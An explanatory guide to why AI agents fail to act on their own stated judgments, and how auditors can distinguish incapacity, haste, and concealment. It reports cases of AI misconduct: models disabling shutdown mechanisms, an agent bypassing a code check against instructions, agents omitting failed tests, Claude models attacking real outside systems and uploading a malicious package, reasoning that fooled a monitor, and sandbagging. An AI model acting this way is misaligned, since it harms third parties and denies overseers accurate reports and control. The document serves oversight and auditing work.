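Training makes some actions more likely than others, and a strong habit may override a conclusion the model has just written. If training rewards a coding agent for finished work and never checks whether it ran the tests, the agent may learn to finish without running them. In a transcript of this failure, the agent has recently said it would act and its tools work, but it does what it usually does instead. If habit is the cause, the same substitution should recur across unrelated tasks.

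#### The Greedy Agents study

The most detailed evidence comes from Schmied and colleagues' study of small and medium-sized models. Each model had 50 button presses to earn as much as possible, so it had to try enough buttons to find a good one. With ten buttons, Gemma 2 27B tried 6.5 on average and then stopped exploring, usually within about ten presses. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried only 45% of them. Allowing 100 presses in the ten-button game didn't help. The researchers call this greediness because the models kept pressing the best button they had found so far.

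The standard method that the researchers told Gemma 2 27B to follow, in their test of the knowing-doing gap, is called UCB (upper confidence bound). It gives each button this score:

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of presses so far, and n is the number of times the model has pressed this button. An untried button has n = 0, so its score is infinite and the rule always requires trying it.

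The model played 64 games of 50 presses. The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it put the right button on top, even if the numbers were inexact. They then sorted the presses:

| | Pressed the best button already tried | Pressed the button with the highest score | Pressed another button | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calculation correct** | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| **Calculation wrong** | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

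If the best button already tried also had the highest score, the press went in the second column.

The 58% and 21% must be shares of all steps, because the table's six cells add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The paper's text instead presents them as shares of the steps with a correct calculation. Among those steps, the model pressed the right button 24% of the time (21.6/90.3) and the best button already tried 64% of the time, which matches the figure in the paper's introduction. The paper also gives different totals for correct calculations: 87% in the text, 89% in the appendix and 90.3% in the table. These discrepancies don't change the main result that the model usually calculated correctly and then pressed the wrong button.

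The calculation required little knowledge. As long as any button is untried, the model only has to notice this, and a greedy model leaves some buttons untried for most of the game.

It is also unclear how many of these cases are failures to act. In the paper's example, the model had tried only the blue and green buttons. It correctly gave the untried buttons an infinite score and added, "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. The press followed from the model's stated conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted its own figures, so the division into observation, conclusion and action would class this as a wrong conclusion. The model's next input listed only presses and rewards, so its plan to explore later was also lost immediately.

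#### What reinforcement learning changed

The researchers then trained two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, by reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning. A model wrote its reasoning and pressed a button, and training increased the probability of reasoning and presses that earned more reward. A response without a valid button received a five-point penalty.

After 30,000 updates, the 2B model tried about 12 percentage points more of the ten buttons, although its exploration had first declined. When the record contained at most ten repetitions of a press, the share of choices that copied it fell from 70% to 35%, but copying stayed high after many repetitions. Adding a point of reward for each untried button had a larger effect, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Both models generally earned more reward after training, though in at least one setting the untrained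 9B model did better over 50 presses. The researchers suggest that the trained model's extra exploration may have lost more reward than it gained in so short a game.

These results show that training can change the habit, but not where the habit came from. The first version of the paper attributes the copying to the models' original training on text. The later version adds that the models may lack the ability to do better.

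According to the paper's abstract, the training also narrowed the knowing-doing gap. However, the researchers trained only the smaller models and measured the gap only on the 27B model, because the smaller ones struggled to calculate the scores. The increase in exploration doesn't show that the trained models acted more often on correct calculations. *PaperGuide* reports a more direct comparison, using a 7B model trained to read scientific papers efficiently. In the same kind of button test, this model acted on 50.3% of its correct calculations, compared with 41.6% for the model without that training. Unlike Gemma 2 27B, however, both models seldom calculated correctly.

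#### Later research

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and all the models in the study are far weaker than current ones. Researchers have since questioned both the explanation and the remedy. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) suggests that a trained model may earn more in such games without learning to explore reliably. An auditor should therefore check both the model's score and which actions it takes after training.

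*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that part of the gap arises because good strategies sometimes require random choices, which models make badly. Even leading models could convert random numbers from one distribution to another but could not reliably produce random numbers themselves. This might explain why an agent that concludes it should check one file in ten at random then always checks the first. It doesn't explain the result for Gemma 2 27B, because UCB makes no random choices when one button has the highest score.

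Caution can also be a habit, as it seems to have been for the poker agent that kept calling when its rule required a raise. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer-treatment decisions, found that models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but did not follow it in their final decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. The rate was highest for the most cautious models, led by Qwen 3.6-Plus. When guidelines allowed two or three equally acceptable treatments, such models would list the right one and then ask for more information instead of choosing.

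Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate of missing actions, but mainly because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one. A low rate therefore doesn't prove good judgment. The scoring program also checked only whether a model mentioned the correct step. The model may have mentioned it only as an option, so the rates probably overstate how often models failed to act on a conclusion.

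The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Anthropic, in its review of training data, found that the model sometimes avoided tasks requiring extensive counting by hand or similar repetitive work. An agent with this tendency might well conclude that it should check all 400 rows of a table and then check only a few. The card does not trace the tendency to a particular reward, so any explanation of its origin is conjecture.

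A developer can check for a learned habit by running the same situations on versions of the model saved at different stages of training. If the agent starts skipping the tests after a particular stage, that stage is the likely source. An outside auditor usually lacks those versions, but can check whether the agent still skips the tests in short tasks with working tools. If it does, that would rule out the earlier causes but wouldn't prove that training is responsible.

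### Reasoning in place of acting

An agent may also keep deliberating when it should act. In *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025), the researchers gave agents real software bugs to fix and compared 19 models, some trained to reason at length and some not. They define overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment, and describe three patterns:

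- **Analysis paralysis:** The agent makes ever more elaborate plans but carries out little of them.
- **Rogue actions:** After an error, the agent issues several actions at once, each of which assumes that the previous one worked.
- **Premature disengagement:** The agent ends the task because it predicts success or failure, without checking. In one example, it announces that a change fixes the problem and finishes without having made the change.

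Analysis paralysis is closer to a judgment-action gap than rogue actions or early disengagement are. Rogue actions are nearly the opposite, because the agent does too much. An agent that disengages early may be doing what it concluded it should do, but the conclusion is wrong.

#### The scores

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each run, without being told whether the fix had worked, and gave it one score from 0 (always interacting with the environment) to 10 (relying completely on its own reasoning). Its scores correlated strongly with those of four experts on 20 runs. But a single score cannot show how often each pattern occurred. A low score also does not guarantee good work, since under the judge's instructions an agent that repeats the same failing fix scores 0 as long as it waits for the result each time.

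Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, about 1.6 times the other models' 2.2, although the paper's introduction describes the difference as nearly threefold. The paper also reports 4,018 runs in its abstract but 3,908 in its results. Across models, each additional point of overthinking went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower for reasoning models and 16 points lower for the others.

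A weak model might both plan too much and fix fewer bugs, so this comparison does not show that overthinking causes failure. A second result is more informative because it compares runs on the same bug. OpenAI's o1, set to reason briefly, fixed 21.0% of the bugs. When the researchers ran it twice on each bug and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3%. Choosing between the two runs at random should not have raised the rate. The score therefore helps predict which run will succeed, although the judge may partly have been recognising bad fixes.

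#### More reasoning is not always worse

o1 had a higher average overthinking score when set to reason briefly (2.8) than when set to reason at length (2.4). The paper's text reports a 35% difference, but these averages differ by only 14%. Schmied and colleagues likewise found that a small model explored more when it reasoned before each press, and performed better when they doubled the limit on its reasoning during training. An auditor should therefore look for reasoning that returns to the same "I should" several times with no tool call in between, rather than treat a long chain of thought as a fault in itself.

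Some apparent overthinking may have come from the format in which the software required the model to issue actions. When o1 could use its built-in format for tool calls instead of writing actions as text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. An agent that has trouble issuing actions will produce a record with plenty of reasoning and few actions. The researchers doubt that the format explains the whole improvement, because it raised o1's score on a separate test of tool use only from 36% to 41%.

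An auditor can test whether further reasoning keeps the agent from acting by rerunning it from the stated judgment with a cap on reasoning, after which it must either call a tool or end its turn. The agent should be free to choose any tool, so that the setup does not steer it toward a particular action. If the agent takes the action it had concluded it should take more often with the cap than without it, the extra reasoning made that action less likely. If it acts just as rarely with the cap, the extra reasoning was not the cause.

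### Competition at the moment of output

Sometimes a model reaches a conclusion and writes something else without changing its mind. Anthropic calls one form of this "answer thrashing" in its system card for Opus 4.6. During training, the model worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 cm², but repeatedly wrote 48. It noticed the error each time ("I keep writing 48 by accident") and eventually said it would answer 48 because its fingers were possessed. Its final answer derived 24 correctly, then gave 48 in the answer box without comment.

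The likely cause was a wrong answer key. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems where training had rewarded an incorrect answer, as it had rewarded 48 here. The memorised answer then competed with the one the model had just calculated.

Anthropic examined the model's internal activations in this case and found support for that account. One method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, traced the 48 to a feature that promotes "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. Another, which translates activations into text, produced a description that gave 48 as the standard answer. These results are good evidence, but only about one transcript. Anthropic did not see such distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to be at all common outside training.

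The Opus 4.6 card gives no frequency for answer thrashing. Its 0.5% figure is the share of training episodes in which a feature associated with panic was active, including many without any thrashing. *Answer Thrashing*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives a frequency of about 0.01% of transcripts for that model, roughly 70% lower than for Opus 4.6. That implies about 0.03% for Opus 4.6, or one transcript in 3,000.

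In one of the summary's examples, Mythos Preview was trying to write the variable name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" in some code but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". The model usually recovered from such slips, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer. The same kind of slip in a tool call could make an agent run the wrong command.

Answer thrashing is rarely silent, because comments on it often appear in the model's reasoning. But a user who sees only the final answer may find a correct derivation followed by a wrong result, with no explanation.

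An agent may conclude that it should run the tests but write a closing summary instead, because its training strongly favours one at that point. This could explain some missing actions, but it is a conjecture, since the evidence concerns memorised answers. To test whether an answer was memorised, an auditor can give the model the problem many times and make it answer before any reasoning. If it nearly always gives the suspected answer, that answer did not come from the calculation.

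#### Refusals that vanish before the answer

Research on refusals provides evidence that a model's inclination can disappear just before it answers. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse a request. They applied the probe throughout the reasoning of several open models responding to harmful requests. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The models then often complied. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

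The probe may have learned partly to recognise harmful subjects, because its training examples paired refusals of harmful requests with answers to ordinary ones. That cannot fully explain why its score drops just before the answer, since the subject of the request doesn't change at that point. The researchers also found causal evidence. When they weakened a small share of each model's components that appeared to work against refusal, the models complied with harmful requests less often. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the drop and led to more refusals.

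A probe's prediction is not a stated judgment, so these cases are judgment-action gaps only where the model also wrote that it should refuse.

An auditor without access to activations can find where a model's decision took shape by resampling. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) splits a model's reasoning into sentences, then has the model finish its response ten times from the prompt alone and ten times from the end of each sentence. The decision took shape at the sentence after which the outcomes change.

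Rerunning an agent from successive points in its reasoning can also help locate where it went wrong when it skipped tests. Suppose the agent runs the tests in 9 of 10 reruns that start just after "I should run the tests", and in 9 of 10 that start after the next sentence. After a third sentence, "The function now handles every date format", it runs them in only 1 of 10. The third sentence probably led the agent to skip the tests. If the rate instead stays at 9 in 10 up to the final message, either the original run skipped the tests by chance or the failure arose in the last few words. Ten reruns are enough to reveal a drop from 9 to 1, but a drop from 9 to 7 could easily be chance.

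### Traces and tests

A single run can involve more than one cause, so a positive test for one does not rule out the others. "Experimental" in the last column means researchers changed something and saw the behaviour change.

| Cause | Trace in the transcript | Confirming test | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised tool call | Raw output contains call-like text, but the log has no call | Run the same output through a corrected parser | Observed directly in agent runs |
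| Turn ends after an announcement | Run stops right after a commitment | Send a neutral "continue" and count the calls | User reports; conjecture about how common it is |
| Commitment removed from the input | The sentence is in the transcript but not in the model's later input | Read the exact input at the deadline | Certain where the scaffold discards past reasoning |
| Commitment outweighed by a long history | The sentence is still in the input, many steps back | Shorten the history in between | Experimental for copying by a very small model; otherwise conjecture |
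| Habit from training | The same substitution recurs in short, unrelated tasks | Compare versions from different stages of training | Experimental for exploration by small models; conjecture for skipped checks |
| Reasoning in place of acting | "I should" recurs with few calls in between | Cap the reasoning and leave the choice of tool open | Mostly correlational; conjecture as a cause |
| Competing answer | Reasoning and output differ, often with a remark about it | Force answers before any reasoning | Internal analysis of one transcript; conjecture for tool calls |
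| Refusal lost before the answer | Reasoning favours refusal, but the answer complies | Resample after each sentence | Experimental in poorly aligned open models |

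## Deciding whether a missing action shows misalignment or a capability failure

Suppose a coding agent tests its own work, sees one test fail, and writes, "I should report the failed test." Its final message says only, "I have updated the function." An auditor has checked that the scaffold worked and that the sentence was still in the model's input. The developer still needs to know whether the omission shows misalignment or a capability failure, because the remedies differ. A checklist at the end of the task may be enough if the agent loses track of test results, but an agent that leaves out whatever makes its work look bad may fill in the checklist falsely.

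*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating alarming behaviour in AI models, calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise that it was causing harm. If an agent writes "I should report the failed test" and then leaves the failure out of its final message, the earlier sentence doesn't prove what the agent knew when it wrote that message, because the sentence may have had little influence on it. It is easier to test whether the agent can report failures reliably, and whether its omissions depend on something other than ability.

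### The argument for a capability failure

1. The agent stated the right judgment openly, where its developer could read it.
2. It gained nothing by not acting.
3. It errs inconsistently. From the same point in the run, it sometimes acts and sometimes doesn't.
4. An agent that was avoiding the action would probably have hidden its judgment, gained something, and avoided the action every time.
5. The agent therefore probably cannot take the action reliably.

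A model's openness is weak evidence against misalignment, because a model can be just as open about a bad motive. For example, an agent described in the post wrote that fixing some errors "would be a lot of work" and then took a forbidden shortcut.

The second premise is hard to establish because a habit from training can persist in a run where it brings no reward, and outside auditors rarely know what training rewarded.

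An agent that acts on its conclusions only some of the time may still have a disposition to skip actions, just as a hasty person skips some checks but not all. The times it does act show that it has the means to. The argument for a capability failure is much stronger if omissions become more common as the task gets harder, for example if the agent forgets more failures when it has more test results to track.

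### The argument for misalignment

1. Leaving out the action helps the agent finish the task or please a grader.
2. Its errors run in one direction. It omits failed tests but never omits passed ones.
3. When the incentive changes, it acts.
4. An inability would not depend on the incentive.
5. The omission therefore reflects what the agent is disposed to pursue or disregard.

The first premise is true of nearly every skipped step, including innocent ones, because skipping a step always saves time. Errors that all go in one direction can also come from a lack of ability. For example, an agent that summarises badly may leave out failures because they take more explaining than passes.

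The third premise matters most, since an agent that acts when the incentive changes was evidently able to act. But a new incentive can also change how the model understands its instructions. In one experiment described in the post, DeepSeek R1 read a document about what would happen if it scored too well on a mathematics test. It often took the document as an instruction to do badly, so someone who saw only the scores could have wrongly concluded that the model was protecting itself.

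In another experiment, models solving mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow the shutdown. They stopped doing this when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems. The post lists ten such cases to show that alarming behaviour can have a benign explanation. Its authors chose the cases to make that point, so the list is not evidence of how often the explanation is benign.

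### Haste and caution as a third answer

An agent may have a stable tendency, such as haste or caution, that is neither an inability nor a hidden goal. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure such tendencies. More of a capability always helps, but too much or too little of a tendency can cause failure. In the paper's example, a model chooses between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, even if both can do the arithmetic.

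Before a final rescaling, their formula for the chance of success is:

P = σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and a sets how sharply success falls outside that range. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the first factor is small when the tendency is too weak, and the second factor is small when it is too strong. If there is no upper limit, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to a standard model of ability.

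The researchers pushed models from six families towards extreme haste or extreme caution and gave them questions easy enough that ability should not matter. A tendency measured on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone. Because the researchers induced the tendencies, the results show that the method can detect haste or caution, but not how stable these are in an ordinary agent.

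The agent that complained about the work was Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. It had to add an automatic check to a code library and then save a small file. The library already contained many errors of the kind the check detects, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors.

The post describes tests of several explanations. When there were fewer errors, the model took the shortcut less often, as a lazy agent would. When asked about the same situation in the third person, it never said that the errors should be left alone, so it had probably not misunderstood the task. When allowed to choose how widely a reviewer would look, it chose the narrow review, which would have missed the shortcut, no more often after cheating than after honest work. The post concludes that the laziness was real but finds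 no substantial evidence of misalignment, and it warns that the model may have recognised the test.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because having fewer errors to fix also makes the task easier, so a model that struggled with long repairs would show the same pattern. The conclusion also depends on the definition of misalignment. If misalignment includes any disposition to disregard what users want, then laziness that leads a model to break an explicit instruction is mild misalignment, even if the model has no hidden goal. Caution is misalignment only if users didn't want it. An auditor should name the specific disposition, since "misaligned" alone could mean either haste or deceit.

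### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether models fail the same way each time. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that remains after averaging over runs, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. The researchers call variance divided by error "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means every error is the same, and a value of 1 means the errors have no consistent direction.

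Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The models made less consistent errors the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This pattern also appeared among runs on the same question, where longer runs were about as accurate as shorter ones, so difficulty does not fully explain it. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

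For a single yes-or-no action, the measure adds little because it equals the rate at which the agent acts. Suppose the agent reports the failed test with probability p, and the auditor scores a report as 1 and an omission as 0. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p.

Incoherence is more useful when measured across several tasks. Suppose two agents each omit half of their failed tests. One omits them in half of its reruns of every task, so its incoherence is 0.5. The other always omits them in five tasks and never in five others, so its incoherence is 0. The auditor can then look for what the five tasks with omissions have in common.

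Consistent errors do not prove misalignment, however. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that a model can err consistently because it lacks an ability, and that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In reply, the "Hot Mess" researchers accepted that "coherence" was a confusing term, but maintained that a deceptive model would err consistently because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. This holds only if the model deceives consistently, since one that withheld effort in a random fifth of its runs would look unreliable.

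### Five tests of an unreported failure

To find out why the coding agent did not report its failed test, an auditor can change one thing at a time and count how often the agent then reports it. The auditor should separate three explanations: the agent may lose track of the failed test (a capability failure), hurry to finish (a disposition), or leave out what makes its work look bad (concealment, a more serious disposition). The counts and probabilities for this agent are illustrative.

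The auditor **resamples** the agent by rerunning it 100 times from just after "I should report the failed test", changing nothing. The agent reports the failure in 40 runs, so it is able to report, and the original omission was not a rare accident. This count is the baseline for the other tests.

To make the action easier, the auditor removes most of the steps between the failure and the final message. If the agent had been losing track of results, it should now report the failure far more often, but the number of reports rises only to 44. An edit that reduced the agent's work would have been less useful, because a hasty agent would also report more often after it.

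**Instructing the agent explicitly.** The auditor adds, "Mention every failed test in your final message," and the count rises to 90. The agent can evidently report reliably when told to, but this doesn't distinguish haste from concealment, since an agent that wants to please will also follow a clear instruction. In *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to help another model solve mathematics problems, and often copied the practice answers into the prompt. It stopped when the scaffold made it state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The post interprets the original behaviour as poor judgment rather than an intent to cheat.

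The auditor edits the task so that the failed test covers another team's code. Reporting the failure no longer makes the agent's own work look bad, so an agent that conceals its own failures should report this one more often. The count is 42.

Changing one detail of a task can greatly affect how often a model acts. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files showed that its main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model raised concerns in 65% of runs. When only the recipient changed, the rate ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for its landlords. The model could have written the same warning to any of them, so a lack of ability cannot explain the difference. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, the largest effect of any single change, although ethics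 was not the reason the model gave most often.

**The auditor can change whether the agent thinks it is observed.** Here, the auditor tells the agent that a reviewer will compare its message with the test log. This makes concealment risky, but the count only rises to 45. A small change is weak evidence, because the agent may already suspect a test. Aditya and Gerson distinguish an agent that works out what a test measures, and so can adjust its behaviour, from one that only notices that its surroundings seem artificial. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others.

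#### How the results shift the odds

To combine the results, the auditor estimates how likely each one would be under each explanation:

| Result | If it loses track | If it is hasty | If it conceals failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in 40 of 100 reruns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Easier: barely changes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Instructed: rises to 90 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Other team's code: barely changes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
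| Told of a reviewer: barely changes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% probability that the agent loses track, 40% that it is hasty and 10% that it conceals failures. For each result, the auditor multiplies the current probabilities by the numbers in that result's row and rescales them to add up to 100%. After the first three results, the probabilities are 16%, 77% and 6%. After all five, they are 17%, 82% and 1%, so haste is the best explanation.

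The last two tests could have changed this conclusion. Suppose the count had risen to 80 for the other team's code, and the auditor gave this result a probability of 0.1 under each of the first two explanations and 0.7 under concealment. The probability of concealment would have risen from 6% to 33%. A similar jump when the agent learned of the reviewer, with a probability of 0.1 under each of the first two explanations and 0.5 under concealment, would then have raised it to 71%.

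These figures are only as reliable as the estimates in the table. Multiplying those estimates also assumes that the tests don't share a flaw. If the agent recognised every edited transcript as artificial, five results could provide little more evidence than one. An edit may also change more than the auditor intended. For example, moving the failure to another team's code may make it seem irrelevant to the user.

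The tests don't require access to the model's activations, and such access may not help much in choosing which tests to run. In its CHIVE project, Anthropic asked models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Those that could also read the other model's activations did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

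Anthropic had to make this kind of judgment in 2026, after four Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the three incidents known at the time. Anthropic judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had treated the real systems as part of a simulation, as their instructions suggested.

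In September, after rerunning the models from many points in the transcripts, Anthropic changed its verdict on these three incidents and disclosed the fourth. It found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and the other was recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

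#### Claude Mythos 5

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It had written early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that it was in a simulation and went ahead.

Anthropic showed each tool result from the run separately to other copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly said so for only about 1%. This suggests that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. But the comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not read the instruction that ruled out internet access, and they had to answer a question that the original could ignore.

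Reruns with edited evidence are more informative. Adding signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Its belief about the target was therefore probably not why it continued. A direct statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

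When reminded to attack only the systems named in the task, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if three more turns came in between. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues an activity partly because it was already doing it. A single test with an explicit instruction could therefore make an agent look more controllable than it is.

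The model also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described a question as private (27%, up from 13%). This suggests that the expected audience affected its answers, though Anthropic does not consider the effect large.

The evidence fits a reckless disposition better than an inability or a hidden goal. Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the model to conceal what it had done. But the model's reasoning was persuasive enough to mislead a monitoring system, which flagged about 1% of the actions when it read the reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

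#### The model that stopped

An internal research model at first seemed to behave much better. It broke into another organisation's system, but stopped after recognising the name of a real company and declaring it out of scope. Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign in its July statement.

When Anthropic reran the model from that point, however, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the good outcome may have been partly luck. Anthropic notes that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step could still be likely to stop eventually, but only if its decisions are fairly independent of each other. When Anthropic inserted into the model's reasoning a statement that the situation was real, the model stopped every time.

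Anthropic also changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then always gave up within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. This suggests that it had previously persisted partly because it had no accepted way to quit.

#### Comparison with a silent gap

Since stopping counts as an action, a model that concludes it should stop and then carries on can show a silent gap. None of the four clearly did:

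| Model | What it concluded | Why this is not a clear silent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The upload would be wrong on the real internet | It gave a reason for continuing, that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | The real company was out of scope | It stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | It did not conclude that it should stop |
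| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It should abandon the task | The command for doing so did not work |

In the first and third cases, the failure arose when the model drew its conclusion. Opus 4.7 seldom considered whether it had permission. When a notice on the company's system said that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which the model engaged with that system fell from about 69% to 23%. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. It could still have left other people's systems alone, but it never questioned whether it had permission to attack them.

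The research model's answers to a follow-up question look more like a gap between judgment and action. Anthropic asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 cases, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task anyway. However, its judgment was conditional, and it usually either argued that the condition was not met because the target was simulated or narrowed what it was doing. It also made the judgment only because Anthropic asked.

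One of Aditya and Gerson's runs with the investor email is a closer match. Kimi K2.5 wrote that it should not simply hide the legal problems, and later that it would make sure the email explained the contract's complexities. The researchers still classify the run as one where the model did its task without disclosing the problems. If the email did leave them out, the model broke its commitment without giving a reason.

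### Deliberate underperformance

An agent might also fail on purpose while appearing unable to succeed. When a model does this in a test, researchers call it sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains how neuropsychologists detect something similar in people who may be faking memory loss. They ask the person many multiple-choice questions. Someone who doesn't know the answers should do about as well as someone guessing, so a person who does much worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them.

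On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right and would get 10 or fewer less than once in a thousand attempts, so a score that low suggests that a model isn't just guessing. A single wrong answer is evidence of almost nothing, because a guesser is wrong three times in four. A missing action is even harder to interpret. If a coding agent doesn't report failed tests, there is no chance rate of reporting to compare its behavior with.

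Even many answers may not reveal whether a model is underperforming deliberately. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B, when told to underperform, favoured particular answer positions rather than avoiding the correct answers. It chose the fifth or sixth option in 58% of its responses. That pattern is a warning sign, but the paper acknowledges that a more sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of answers of a model that lacks the ability.

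An agent that deliberately omits failures from its reports might do so only in long runs, where forgetting is plausible. Its transcript could then be identical to that of an agent that had lost track. Resampling might not distinguish them, because both would report the failure in some reruns and not in others. The auditor would have to vary the length of the run separately from the incentive to omit failures. If the agent omits failures in long runs only when they reflect badly on its own work, forgetting is no longer a good explanation.

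## Getting agents to act on their conclusions or say why they did not

A remedy works only if it addresses the reason the agent didn't act. Firmer instructions won't help if the scaffold fails to recognise the agent's tool calls, and fixing the parser won't help if the agent leaves out failed tests because they look bad.

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised tool call | Correct the parser, or use the model's built-in format for tool calls | OpenAI's o1 fixed far more bugs when it could use its built-in format |
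| Turn ends after an announcement | Have the scaffold continue the turn, or instruct the model not to end on a plan | OpenAI recommends the instruction but gives no success rates |
| Commitment lost or outweighed in a long run | Keep a list of open commitments and check it before the turn ends | Indirect, from agents that had to remember delayed tasks |
| Habit from training | Reward the action itself | Small models explored more after such training, but the experiments did not cover skipped checks |
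| Concealment | Compare the agent's report with the log | Finds false reports but does not remove the disposition |

### Instructions

OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 told developers to remind the model that when it says it will make a tool call, it should "ACTUALLY make the tool call" instead of ending its turn. This failure is almost exactly what happened in the case of the missing network drive.

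OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to the company's current models, contains a broader instruction. If the model is about to end its turn with a plan or a suggested next step, it should carry out that step itself if authorised. It should stop only if the scope of the task has changed significantly, something blocks it, the user must make a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. Another sample prompt instructs the model to check its work and finish any remaining verification before it ends a turn.

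According to OpenAI, these prompts address behaviours seen in GPT-6.2, so the problem did not disappear with GPT-4.1. But OpenAI does not say how often the behaviours occur, and a company might recommend such a prompt even if the failure affected one response in a thousand. The two guides may also concern different failures. GPT-4.1 announced tool calls that it didn't make, whereas OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes proposes a next step and waits for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. An agent that asks "Shall I run the tests?" is not silently failing to act, because the user can see that it is waiting for an answer.

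Instructions can have large effects, as the safety guidelines did in the study of risk knowledge, but those effects can fade quickly. Anthropic's reminder to Claude Mythos 5 to stay within the task's scope lost much of its effect within three turns. An instruction at the top of the prompt may therefore do little to make an agent carry out a commitment two hundred steps later.

Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI's sample coding prompt discourages new tests unless the user or the repository requires them or they would catch a specific fault that existing tests would miss. An agent given this prompt may write "I should add a test" and then, correctly, not add one. An auditor should read the agent's instructions before counting the omission as a failure.

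The GPT-6.2 guide also says that if a developer edits an earlier part of the conversation, OpenAI's software discards the model's previous reasoning, along with any commitment that appears only there. Leaving earlier messages unchanged prevents this, but storing commitments elsewhere also protects them from summarising and deletion.

### A commitment register

A commitment register is a list, which the scaffold stores, of the things an agent has said that it should or will do. It resembles the if-then plans that help people act on their intentions, except that the scaffold watches for the right moment. It works in four steps:

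1. **Record the commitment.** When the agent concludes that it should act, it uses a tool to add the action, its target and its trigger to the list. Options such as "I could tidy the imports" stay off the list.
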